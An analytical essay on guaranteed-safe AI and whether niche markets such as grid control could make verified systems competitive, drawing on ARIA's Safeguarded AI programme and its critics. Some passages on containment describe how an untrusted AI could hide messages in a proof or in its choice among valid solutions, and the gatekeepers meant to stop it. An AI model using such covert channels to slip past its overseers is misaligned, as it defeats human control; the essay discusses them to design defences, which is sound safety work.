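# Niche markets as a route to competitive guaranteed-safe AI

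## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what makes it expensive

Guaranteed-safe AI is AI that its developers deploy with a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a stated upper limit on the chance of specified harms, backed by an argument that outsiders can check. The argument relies on three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The name dates from 2024, but much of the technique is older and is known as formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program, circuit or controller meets a stated specification.

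Most AI on sale today comes with test results instead. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, sets the two kinds of evidence side by side. An evaluator who tests a model puts a finite set of questions to it and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. A bad result reveals a problem, but a good one gives little confidence about prompts outside the set. A guarantee of the kind Dalrymple wants covers every starting condition $C$ in a defined and possibly infinite family $I$:

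$$\text{for all } C \in I:\quad P(\text{the system's course from } C \text{ is unsafe}) \le p$$

Such guarantees are costly to produce, and people who favour them disagree about how the cost will fall. One proposal is to sell guaranteed-safe systems first to buyers for whom failure is ruinous, such as grid operators or users of security software, and spend the revenue on better tools until the systems can compete more widely. Critics expect those buyers to keep the technology narrow. Others expect general progress in AI to cut the costs even if no one serves these buyers.

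### A controller on a small grid

An island grid might have solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a peak demand of 2 megawatts, with a trained neural network as its controller. Every five minutes the network sets how much power each source supplies. The utility likes it because it wastes less solar power than the old rules did. But nobody can tell by reading its millions of parameters whether it will one day drain the battery just before the generator breaks down.

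The island's world model lists the quantities that matter (battery charge, line voltages, solar output, demand, the state of the generator) and the rules by which they change. Some rules are simple accounting. For example, the battery's charge in five minutes is its charge now, plus what flows in, minus losses and what flows out. Other rules involve uncertainty. Engineers may be able to get a decent estimate of the probability of a generator fault from service records, but trust only a range for cloud cover in an unusual season. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can express both probabilities and, where people don't have them, ranges alone. The model can be vague as long as the island's real behaviour stays within what it allows. Without any model there is little to prove, because, as Dalrymple points out, a specification that mentions only the neural network's inputs and outputs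 can capture robustness to small changes in the input but not any physical kind of safety.

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) offers suitable kinds of requirements for the specification: voltage never drops below a set level, and a set number of minutes of backup power is always available. If the islanders choose fifteen minutes, the battery must always hold at least 0.5 megawatt-hours to supply 2 megawatts for that long.

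The verifier can now prove that the battery keeps its reserve, and in this example the proof is short. One five-minute step at full demand takes at most 0.17 megawatt-hours out of the battery. Suppose the network may draw on the battery only if it holds at least 0.67 megawatt-hours at the start of the step, and the diesel generator carries the load otherwise. Either way, a battery that starts the step with at least 0.5 megawatt-hours ends it with at least 0.5. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the reserve holds for as long as the assumptions do.

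The argument concerns a simple gatekeeper placed around the neural network, not the network's internals. The gatekeeper lets an AI act only after a verifier has checked the action, or the whole policy, against a specification. Dalrymple describes a more general version in which the verifier must certify, before every action, that a backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. His larger ambition is to certify the trained network itself before anyone installs it, which is much harder.

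The proof for a real grid would be too long for an engineer to write out on a page. The usual solution is a proof certificate, which is evidence for a claim, in a form that a small, trusted program can check regardless of how the evidence was found. An opaque AI system can then search for the evidence. If it makes a mistake or cheats, the checker rejects the certificate.

The islanders are guaranteed fifteen minutes of reserve, provided that demand stays under 2 megawatts, the generator starts when called and can carry the full load, and the battery gauge is accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover voltage or an intruder who tampers with the gauge. If a hotel opens next summer and raises peak demand to 2.3 megawatts, the theorem will still be true, but it will no longer describe the island, because the same 0.5 megawatt-hours will last only thirteen minutes. Dalrymple's own proposal has the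 same condition. Its guarantee holds as long as the deployment is consistent with the mathematical model, and operators monitor the running system to detect when it no longer is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, likewise credits formal verification with a 100% guarantee only "given specified assumptions".

### How much the word "guaranteed" covers

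"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", the paper that introduced the term, grades both world models and verifiers by strength. The lowest grade for world models is having no explicit model, which leaves the developers' assumptions about the world unexamined in the training data. The next is a learned simulator that predicts well but that nobody can inspect. Higher grades include explicit, probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have audited line by line. Models near the top are proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest grade needs no particular model, because its guarantees would hold in any possible world.

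Verifiers range from no check at all to formal proof, with hand-picked tests, automated searches for failures, and statistical estimates with known error bounds in between. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly treats formal verification as a special case of quantitative risk bounds, which industry already uses for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

A high grade on one scale doesn't make up for a low grade on the other. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator may not hold for the real system. A buyer needs to ask for both grades and the bound on failures, since "guaranteed" can mean at most one failure in ten thousand years or one in ten. ARIA's programme aimed high on both scales from the start, with human-audited models and machine-checked certificates, and that choice explains much of the cost.

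### Four costs

The first expense is the world model. The island's model fits on a page, but a national grid's must keep up with thousands of renewable sources, batteries and smart devices across which the grid balances supply and demand. Dalrymple lists updating network models for new rooftop solar as a possible application in its own right, which gives some idea of the labour involved. He also requires teams of humans to audit the models, because the whole certification depends on them, so a utility can't just have an opaque network build them and accept the result.

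People then have to agree on the specification. A clinic on the island might want an hour of reserve instead of fifteen minutes, while most households would take ten minutes and a lower bill. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 successor to Dalrymple's thesis, counts among the programme's open problems how to make such choices about acceptable risk in a way that the affected people would accept. The wording can also be wrong. One sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis allows at most a one-in-ten-thousand probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. On the island, doing nothing could also lead to a blackout, so a careless controller that caused the same blackout would pass, because its victims would have been harmed anyway. A proof-checker would not detect this flaw, which can be fixed by comparing the AI with the old rulebook instead of with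 inaction.

Proofs are the expense that most people think of. Ammann reports that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and doubts that anyone can find a closed-form proof that a neural network running a power grid keeps it stable. She prefers to train a second network to supply the certificate. The classic model for such a certificate is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the system runs. If one exists, the system settles down. Finding one may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes far less. Engineers may still have to repeat the search after they retrain the controller or revise the world model. A certificate also has to convince outsiders such as regulators, who need good reason to think that the proof applies to the system actually installed.

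If AI makes proof search easy, the rest of the work does not automatically become easier. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must read carefully. Her programme is building tools to help them do so, but progress in proof search does not guarantee that such tools will make human review easy too.

Finally, guaranteed safety reduces performance, and the island example shows how to measure the loss. The specification requires any controller, verified or not, to leave 0.5 megawatt-hours idle in the battery. The proof requires a further 0.17. The unaided network may well predict that demand at three in the morning will be far below 2 megawatts, so that it could safely run the battery lower, but the simple argument can't use that prediction. A better world model, with a separate ceiling on demand for each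 hour, would recover most of the loss. A cruder one, with an overcautious ceiling of 3 megawatts, would raise the threshold from 0.67 to 1 megawatt-hour. A developer can therefore spend less on modelling and more on diesel, or the reverse.

How much this matters depends on what the buyer would use otherwise. Grid operators already keep backup plants running at partial capacity and hold gas or coal generation ready when renewable power is abundant. Dalrymple says they do this because they lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. He puts Britain's annual spending on balancing the grid at over £3 billion, though he does not say how much of that a better controller could save. A verified controller might therefore perform worse than an unverified one and still improve on present practice. The 2024 thesis aimed higher, for a learned controller that would beat uncertified baselines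 on both performance and resilience, at least in simulation. That was a target for the programme, not evidence that verification leaves performance intact.

### Niches, beachheads and learning curves

Only some of these costs recur with every sale. The proof-checker written for the island can be reused on the next one, as can much of the battery model. But the next island will need its own demand forecast, and the argument about fifteen minutes will have to start over.

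A niche market is a limited group of buyers who pay more than the general market for one property, here the guarantee. A niche that a firm enters in order to reach larger markets is a beachhead market. The firm usually hopes for a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a regular percentage, the learning rate, with each doubling of cumulative output. For guaranteed-safe AI, it is not obvious what counts as a unit. The tenth grid controller may closely resemble the ninth, while the first controller for an insulin pump may share only the checker with either. How much experience in one domain lowers costs in the next therefore depends on transfer, the reuse of tools, proofs, models or skills built for an earlier domain.

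### What "competitive" can mean

People who say that guaranteed-safe AI could become competitive may have any of three goals in mind, and they are very unequal in difficulty.

The most modest aim is to win buyers inside a niche. A verified controller for a power grid then has to beat whatever else the grid operator can use, which may not include unverified AI. The University of Oxford's *Sageflex safeguarded AI agents for grid edge flexibility*, a project description for work on coordinating small electricity users and producers, says that system operators don't adopt controllers made up of many learning agents because these lack safety guarantees. The project exists to supply those guarantees, so its claim is a reason to look at what operators buy but does not establish demand. If the claim is right, a learning controller needs a guarantee before operators will consider it, and its main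 competitor is the set of rules they already use.

A more ambitious goal is to make verified systems valuable enough that rival AI developers would agree to use nothing else for a time. No individual customer has to prefer them. Dalrymple estimates that such an agreement could hold if verified systems yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and if the period of restraint lasted less than fifteen years. Behind the estimate stands a small game between two developers, each of whom either restricts itself to verified systems or carries on with mainstream AI. A payoff of 1 stands for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well, and 0 stands for an accident that ruins everyone. In Dalrymple's main case, restraint lasts ten years and yields 16.9% of the unconstrained value in the meantime. A developer's expected payoffs are then:

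| | Rival restricts itself | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts itself | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer does not | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does better by doing what its rival does. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0.66 and racing 0.51; if the rival races, racing yields 0.28 and holding back 0.08. Both outcomes are stable, so a credible agreement could move the two developers from racing to holding back. The result depends heavily on one assumption, a 50% chance that mainstream AI ends in an accident, against 0.6% for the verified kind. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident figure available, not as a measurement. If that risk is below about a third and his other numbers stay the same, a developer does better by breaking the agreement even when its rival keeps it. A developer who thinks the danger is small would need far more than 5% to sign. By May 2026,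 Ammann also judged timely international consensus on a gatekeeper approach to be less likely than the programme had first hoped.

The hardest goal is general competitiveness, meaning that the verified system is good and cheap enough for buyers without special safety needs to choose it over an unverified one. These buyers ignore the guarantee and compare price, speed and range of tasks. The verified system must therefore compete with general-purpose models that draft letters and write software under a single subscription, in settings where nobody has specified what "safe" means. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general models of the day. Even a company that sold verified controllers to every grid operator might not have started work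 on that problem.

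## The case for starting with safety-critical customers

Supporters of the niche route accept that selling controllers to grid operators would leave most of the general problem unsolved. They claim that such customers will pay for tools that nobody would build for the general market, and that others can then use them. In most markets, a safety guarantee is an extra expense, and a developer who takes it on risks losing business to one who doesn't. But customers who can't use AI without a guarantee will buy only from developers who offer one.

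Suppose a company sells its verified controller to the island utility. The utility pays well because it would never have installed the unverified network. It also supplies fault records and a list of requirements. The company uses these and the money to improve its battery model and proof tools, so the second island costs less to serve than the first. After two winters pass without a blackout, a mainland operator who had thought of verified controllers as a research topic asks for a quote. Prices keep falling until customers with less serious concerns, such as a chain of cold stores, find the guarantee cheap enough to buy.

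Each part of this story depends on different facts. The utility could pay a lot for a controller whose components are useless elsewhere, or the tools could become cheap while mainland operators still distrust them.

### ARIA's plan

Dalrymple makes the argument most fully in his 2024 thesis, although in his version the initial money comes from ARIA's grants rather than from customers. He expected three objections from sceptics and assigned one part of the programme to address each.

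Some sceptics hold that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Dalrymple planned to answer them with a tool that would let experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications of power grids, epidemics or research plans. The models would have to fit together, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model changes demand in the grid model. Even if safety can be specified, sceptics can object that training an AI system that provably meets the specification would cost too much. Dalrymple planned to answer this with the learned controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation, though Ammann reports that ARIA later moved its £18 million machine-learning budget into tools. Sceptics might also say that even if such systems are possible and affordable, nobody would use them because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. To refute this, Dalrymple wanted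 an organisation to keep a verified system in everyday production.

The objection that customers won't use guaranteed-safe AI matters most for the niche route, because a controller can perform best in every simulation and still have no buyer. As Dalrymple points out, a product's safety doesn't help if customers won't accept the product in place of a riskier one. But if one organisation used a verified controller, that would refute only the claim that *no one* would, and the rest of the economy could still adopt mainstream AI, as the sceptic predicted.

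Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. An AI adviser or autonomous controller would have to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness, and full deployment would have to be worth billions of pounds in present value. His candidates were grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials, and the allocation of radio channels in 5G networks. In a January 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he expected demonstrations in a few fields around 2028 and was aiming for about £1 billion a year from each. The work was then mostly theoretical, with about 57 mathematicians on it.

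### Choosing the first customers

Dalrymple lists seven criteria for a first application. A national electricity grid meets them fairly well:

| Criterion | What it requires | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Versions of the problem at many sizes, from trivial to beyond current practice | An island, a region, a whole country |
| Known in principle | Scientists understand the phenomenon and can measure it; the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts | Engineers know the physics of power flow |
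| Predictable in principle | Small errors in the starting data don't swamp the forecast | Operators can forecast the next day's demand quite well |
| Need for high trust | Lack of reliability keeps AI out at present | Blackouts are very costly |
| No unmanaged bias | The data are free of systematic bias, or the developers have a plan for it | Most data are physical measurements |
| Large-scale relevance | Benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Britain spends about £3 billion a year on balancing |
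| Existing baseline | Current methods to compare the new system with | Operators already have rules and backup plants |

Good science, predictability and clean data keep the world model practical to build, while the need for trust gives customers a reason to buy it. Guaranteed-safe AI is therefore unusually easy to build and unusually welcome in a domain that meets all seven criteria. Such a domain is a sensible place to start, but success there would be little evidence of the cost in an average domain. Dalrymple's own list of possible applications includes weather prediction, which fits the criteria poorly because tiny errors in the starting data soon ruin the forecast. A useful guarantee might reach only a few days ahead.

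The scalability criterion also affects when developers can start making money. Dalrymple describes five sizes of problem. The smallest is almost trivial, the second is tricky but can still be analyzed exactly, the third is useful but routine for existing methods, the fourth is at the limit of present practice, and the fifth would be a "game-changer". Developers need the small problems to test their tools, but they can't charge much for solving them, because customers already have methods that work. Sales begin near the upper end of the range, so developers need another source of funding until then, which in Dalrymple's plan is ARIA.

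Grid operators have a reason to want better control. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple says Britain's balancing costs rose sixfold in ten years, from about half a billion pounds a year, and blames the increase on renewable power. He adds that people reasonably don't trust AI systems without safeguards to make balancing decisions. But a guarantee will bring in orders only if the lack of one is the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is old control-room software, or a regulator with no procedure for approving a controller that learns, a proof will not change much. Operators also have alternatives, such as buying more batteries or having an engineer approve every action.

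In Dalrymple's example of monoclonal antibodies, a verified controller would instead compete on cost with skilled staff. These proteins, which doctors use as drugs against many diseases, are grown in bioreactors supervised by biologists with doctorates. Dalrymple expects automated control and quality checks to make the drugs cheaper by orders of magnitude. He gives no breakdown of the costs, but unless automation also raised the yield, even a tenfold reduction would require supervision and checking to make up at least 90% of today's cost.

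Large benefits don't guarantee large revenues either. If a controller cut Britain's balancing costs by a tenth, consumers and companies would save £300 million a year. A developer that collected a tenth of the saving would earn £30 million a year, and would have to pay for the model, the audits and the proofs from that before it improved any tools. The niche argument depends on this revenue rather than on the total saving, which is what Dalrymple's criterion measures.

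Other proponents would begin with computers instead of grids. Ammann appears on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?* with Ben Goldhaber of the AI safety organisation FAR AI, another co-author of the paper that introduced the term. Goldhaber agrees with the criticism that guaranteed safety takes a massive effort even in one domain. "I think we can start small," he says, and he suggests secure hardware as a test bed that would need less effort than the wider domains. Ammann makes a similar case for software, where the specification follows quite naturally from the task. A program should have no bugs that an attacker can exploit, and this can be specified without modelling physical conditions such as cloud cover.

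### From one sale to cheaper tools

Customers also tell developers what to build. Dalrymple first planned to leave research on applications until last, but after feedback on the thesis he moved that research to second, so that people who knew the customers' needs could influence the tools during development. He wanted small early grants to pay for interviews, datasets and tests. The application teams would then set the benchmarks for the machine-learning work. One team that ARIA funds has since interviewed more than 80 professionals in pharmaceutical supply chains.

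Such conversations can prevent a lot of wasted proof work. The island's engineers might mention that the battery gauge reads too high in cold weather, so that when it shows fifteen minutes of reserve, the battery sometimes holds only twelve. A theorist would not find this error in the equations. Once it is in the world model, the company can check for the same fault on every later island.

It is less clear whether other companies benefit. In Dalrymple's plan, the modelling language, the proof-checker and the other shared tools are open-source, while the training methods stay secret because people could misuse them. Application teams own what they build for their own sector, including the models. This gives a company a reason to invest in a good battery model, since competitors can't copy it, but a new competitor gets the checker free and has to fund its own battery model. Ammann keeps much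 the same division in 2026. She thinks commercial sales may attract further investment, but she lists as an open question how verified products can enter commercial use without weakening the reasons to trust them.

Ammann also makes the most direct argument that the expense pays off over time, saying on The Cognitive Revolution that "the cost is maybe much more easily amortized than other safety methods". A developer who relies on tests has to run a new round for each new AI model, often adapting the tests to fit it. By contrast, a world model and a safety specification describe the AI's environment. When the island replaces its neural network, the battery and the fifteen-minute requirement stay the same, and only the proof about the new network may need redoing.

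That advantage is real, but it applies mainly when serving the same customer again. As an example with new customers, suppose the first island controller costs £2 million: £0.4 million for the checker, £0.8 million for the battery and generator models, and £0.8 million for work specific to that island, such as the demand forecast and the talks about the reserve. If the company reuses the checker and models, ten islands cost £9.2 million, or £0.92 million each, less than half the cost of the first. But each additional island still costs at least £0.8 million unless the company also gets better at the local work. A maker of insulin pumps who can reuse only the checker saves £0.4 million and must still pay for the rest. So revenue from grids can make grid controllers much cheaper while barely changing the cost of entering medicine.

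Experience should improve performance as well as cost. Ammann concedes that early specifications will probably forbid more than they need to, because the people writing them will be uncertain and want to cover the real dangers. Some of the AI's benefits will then go unused, which she calls "a trade I'd be willing to make". Goldhaber would bet on recovering more of those benefits over time. On the island, for example, a winter of records might let engineers promise that demand between midnight and five never exceeds 0.8 megawatts. During those hours, the network could then draw the battery down to 0.57 megawatt-hours instead of 0.67, with the same guaranteed reserve. A company with controllers in service collects such records, but a research group working in simulation can't.

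A less welcome way to cut costs is to guarantee less. In a later edition of his thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme to include risk estimates that are only asymptotically correct, meaning that they approach the right answer as the computation grows but may be wrong whenever it stops. He required adversarial training as a precaution. This may be a reasonable compromise, but a buyer who sees the price of "guaranteed" AI fall should check whether the guarantee has weakened.

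### From one market to many

Dalrymple hopes to generalise the procedure for making grid controllers, since a grid controller itself can't design a clinical trial, however cheap it gets. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes a very capable AI system running on isolated hardware, with strict limits on what information passes in or out. People give it a formal description of one problem, such as when to charge batteries given the weather forecast, and it has to return a solution and a proof. Software on the isolated hardware checks the proof and releases only the solution, because the AI could hide messages in a proof. The solution is a special-purpose controller with its own gatekeeper and backup, and the developers can then move on to the next problem.

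The market would therefore grow one formally described problem at a time. Early customers would supply the first descriptions and some practice in writing them. Each new description would still need human review, and Dalrymple imagines large teams approving it in small pieces, as big software companies do with code. The AI would do the laborious search for solutions and proofs. That part of the saving in labor comes from the capable AI system, whose arrival doesn't depend on what grid operators buy. Goldhaber is optimistic about the scale of the work for similar reasons, since he expects better technology and a greater public appetite for large engineering efforts.

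Working deployments could also change people's minds about quantitative guarantees. According to Dalrymple, very little research goes into them because people commonly consider them impossible or impractical. With so little research, few results appear that might correct this opinion. Ammann hopes that deployed systems with guarantees will change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe they can achieve. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme has ended.

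Ammann's favourite comparison is with bridges. She said on The Cognitive Revolution that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now calculate that a given bridge has only a tiny chance of failing under a given load. Once people know that such figures are possible, they can insist on them. Ammann would like society to treat AI the same way and make developers responsible for showing that their systems meet a safety threshold.

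A hospital that looks at a verified grid controller will also want to know how many specialists it took and who paid them. If it took fifty mathematicians and a government grant, the hospital may conclude that verified AI is possible but unaffordable. A second deployment at half the cost, paid for by an ordinary customer, would be much better evidence for the niche route than a spectacular first one.

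### Why a small share of the value might be enough

Verified AI might matter long before it can win an open competition. Dalrymple proposes that developers agree to use only verified systems until they have built defences against AI that escapes human control. His conditions are that this restraint lasts less than fifteen years and that verified systems meanwhile provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Most buyers would ignore a product worth a twentieth of its rival, but the developers might accept that much as temporary income if they feared the alternative enough.

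The decisive quantity is the retained value, the fraction of unconstrained AI's total value that developers keep if they restrain themselves for $T$ years. Dalrymple gives the formula in an appendix. In slightly different notation, it is:

$$\text{retained value} = g^T + a\,(1 - g^T), \qquad g = \frac{1}{1.0533}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the value that verified systems yield during the restraint. Dalrymple discounts future gains at 5.33%, the US central bank's interest rate when he wrote. At this rate, 59.5% of all the value lies more than ten years ahead, and the developers keep all of it. If verified systems yield 16.9% of the other 40.5%, which falls in the first ten years, they add 6.8 percentage points, so the retained value is about 66%, as Dalrymple reports. The appendix uses 16.9% for $a$ in this case, but a caption gives 16.6%, and a description of the main chart in Dalrymple's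 later edition gives 20%, which would raise the retained value to 68%.

A developer whose rival keeps the agreement can now compare two choices. If it also keeps the agreement, it can expect about 99% of the retained value, because Dalrymple allows for a 0.6% risk of an accident and a very small loss for whoever comes second. If it breaks the agreement, it wins the race with a probability of 95%, but half of these victories end in an accident and are worth nothing. In the remaining 5% of cases the careful rival wins and shares the benefits. With $R$ for the retained value, keeping the agreement is better if:

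$$0.99R > 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05R$$

This holds when $R$ is above roughly 50.5%. Each developer then does best to copy its rival, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If $R$ is between about 28% and 50.5%, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by cheating. Below about 28%, they are in deadlock, because both prefer a race to an agreement that everyone keeps.

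A stag hunt still requires trust, because a developer who holds back alone does very badly. Dalrymple decided to make the proof tools public partly to address this problem. He hopes rivals will one day use them to check certificates from each other's AI systems.

### Time counts for more than revenue

The formula gives these retained values for different lengths of restraint and different shares of interim value:

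| Years of restraint | No interim value | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 82% |
| 10 | 59% | 62% | 68% |
| 15 | 46% | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 35% | 39% | 48% |
| 30 | 21% | 25% | 37% |

With ten years of restraint, raising the interim share from 5% to 20% adds about 6 points. With a 5% share, shortening restraint from fifteen years to ten adds about 13 points. Fifteen years of restraint with a 5% share falls just short of a stag hunt, so Dalrymple's two conditions are slightly too loose when both are at their limits. For the situation to be a stag hunt, restraint can last a little over fourteen years with a 5% share, and fifteen years would require a share of almost 9%.

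More surprisingly, the agreement could hold for up to thirteen years even if verified systems earned nothing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple says that people who hope for 10% annual growth won't give it up entirely, but that restraint "suddenly becomes viable" if special-purpose systems can cover 15% of the economy. He mentions a period of about twelve years. For that period, his formula gives a retained value of 61% with a 15% share and 54% with no revenue, so it predicts a stag hunt even without revenue. He may still be right about the politics, which the formula leaves out, because a government would find it hard to defend twelve years of sacrifice with nothing to show for it.

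Beliefs about time also matter more than beliefs about money. Dalrymple's chart puts the prevailing perception at thirty years and a 3% share, which gives a retained value of 23% and means deadlock. He hoped that a successful programme would change the perception to thirteen years and 6%, for a retained value of 54%. Revising only the share would raise the retained value to 26%, still deadlock, while revising only the number of years would raise it to 52%, enough for a stag hunt. A profitable grid controller is good evidence that verified AI can earn money, but it is much weaker evidence for the belief people need to adopt, which is that defences against uncontrolled AI will be ready in thirteen years instead of thirty.

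These results depend on how heavily the developers discount the future. A 5% interim share justifies less than eight years of restraint at a discount rate of 10% a year, which an impatient investor might demand, but more than seventy years at 1%. Dalrymple also assumes that developers who have held back for ten years can immediately get all the benefits that unconstrained AI would have been yielding by then. If they instead have to spend years catching up from where they stopped, they give up more than the formula accounts for.

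The formula describes an agreement to wait, so it can't show that verified systems will ever compete with mainstream ones. Of the about 66 points of value retained in Dalrymple's main case, 59.5 come from unconstrained AI after the restraint ends and 6.8 come from customers in the niche. Those customers could contribute far more if their money and requirements shortened the wait, but Dalrymple treats the number of years and the interim share as separate inputs, which leaves out the link the niche argument relies on.

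With a ten-year wait and a 5% interim share, shortening the wait by one year is worth about as much as adding seven percentage points to the share. A developer who accepted the model would therefore favour customers who buy defences, because defences would shorten the wait. Dalrymple's examples in the Future of Life Institute interview include software and hardware without exploitable bugs, and monitors that look for new pathogens in the air inside aircraft. A 5G operator might pay more for a verified system, but selling to it would shorten the wait only if the developer spent the profits on such defences or could reuse the tools to build them. Ammann's choice of cybersecurity as the programme's first application fits this reasoning better than Dalrymple's original shortlist does.

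## The case that niche markets keep verified AI narrow

Critics of the niche route can accept that a utility would pay for a verified controller and that the second one would cost less than the first. They doubt that selling more of them would lead to verified AI outside such niches. The most detailed criticism comes from two people who like formal verification but think its supporters promise too much. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that for the near future, proofs will cover only computer programs and rough models of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes similar points in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He attended the workshop that drafted the founding paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), and could have been a co-author, but he doesn't believe its core claims. Ammann answered both men in *In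 response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds write mainly about technical feasibility and say little about markets. Their objections still matter for the niche route because they concern what a company can take with it beyond its first market. Some of the argument below extends their points to buyers and suppliers.

### Easy domains come first

ARIA's selection criteria favour domains that are easy to model, so success on a power grid is little evidence that the approach would work in harder domains. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are important. He admits that the two arguments often come from different people.

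Ammann largely agrees about where the boundary lies. She thinks the approach suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, but is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

A grid is much easier to model than a conversation because random variations in demand average out across many homes. Suppose the island has 1,000 homes, and each draws 2 kilowatts half of the time and nothing otherwise. If the homes act independently, total demand averages 1 megawatt and typically strays from that by about 3%. For $n$ such homes the typical relative error is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so for a single home it is 100%. On a cold evening the homes don't act independently, so the modeller has to include the temperature. A chatbot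 deals with one reader at a time, so nothing averages out. Dickson adds that a chatbot's developer can't know what the reader will do with an answer. Someone might post a genuine photograph with a misleading caption, and it isn't obvious which part of the world, or whose mind, a model would need to include to predict the harm.

Ammann answers that generality can come from the workflow. Each application is narrow, but a workflow that produces many of them could cover a wide range of valuable work, including supply chains, research processes and infrastructure. This is a good reply to the objection that one narrow product proves the whole approach narrow, but it doesn't address work that nobody can describe formally. A commenter on her post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left. Ammann says there are more suitable domains than people might think, but she gives no fraction.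 Also, if developers take the easiest domains first, the tenth may cost as much as the first, even with better tools.

Ammann's plan for containing a powerful AI makes it even harder to serve an open-ended market. If 1,024 different charging schedules would all keep the island's fifteen-minute reserve, an untrusted AI that chooses among them can hide a ten-bit message in its choice. Ammann would therefore require a proof that only one solution meets the specification, which could, for instance, require the cheapest schedule and include a rule for breaking ties. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A utility loses nothing, since it wanted the cheapest schedule anyway. But someone who wants a letter drafted will accept any of countless letters, and a page of English carries about two thousand bits even at a low estimate of one bit per character.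 Ammann allows a looser limit on hidden information where uniqueness is too hard to prove, but a limit loose enough for letters would remove most of the protection. The system's safety therefore depends partly on its narrowness.

### The expensive parts don't travel

Hatfield-Dodds describes four levels of thinking about a system: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and physical reality. Each gap between levels is a source of error. He argues that a world model doesn't close the gap to reality, because the developer then has to convince everyone that the model is accurate. He would rather the developer spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

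He also maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that searches for inputs that violate a few properties the programmer has written down. It doesn't require a specification, and he estimates that about a million developers use it. One popular library is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that ordinary buyers avoid writing specifications when they can.

Dickson's example of the gap is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the computer system that guided the landing, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Verification that eliminated every software failure would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. A company could reuse the proof tool on any later product,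 but to prove anything about the other causes of failure, it would need models of parachutes, dust and heat shields, which would be of little use to a hospital.

Ammann replies that a model can leave a lot unspecified and still be correct. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it can't. It doesn't require exact data about the starting conditions, a requirement Dickson considers one of the main obstacles.

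Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about viruses. Dickson claims that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. He compares this with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered twenty minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Ammann answers that a guarantee against infection requires much less. The verifier would check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and, say, 5,000 surface proteins, that would be 150,000 pairs, each in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. She concedes that this is beyond current capabilities and that the rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Dickson's essay mentions other routes to harm, such as inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, and these would need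 their own specifications.

I think Ammann is right about whole-body simulation, because a safety guarantee can omit most of the detail that a precise prediction needs. But this doesn't make the model any easier to reuse in other fields. She could simplify the problem only because of a fact about how viruses enter cells. A grid engineer can't use that fact and has to find a different simplification.

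Omohundro, who co-wrote both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the earlier *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), proposes an even simpler safeguard. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. This avoids automatic judgements about biology, which Hatfield-Dodds had said would take a thousand years of progress. The same list-checking program could guard a pharmacy robot, but the DNA list would be useless there, and the experts spend their time on the list.

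Under Ammann's proposal, the verifier can check that the backup controller could still rescue the system, which is easier to specify than safety in full. This works well on the island, where the diesel generator can take over, but less well for an assistant that sends emails, because a backup can't take back a dangerous recipe once the recipient has read it. The approach requires actions to be reversible for at least a while, and engineers in safety-critical fields have often arranged for that in advance.

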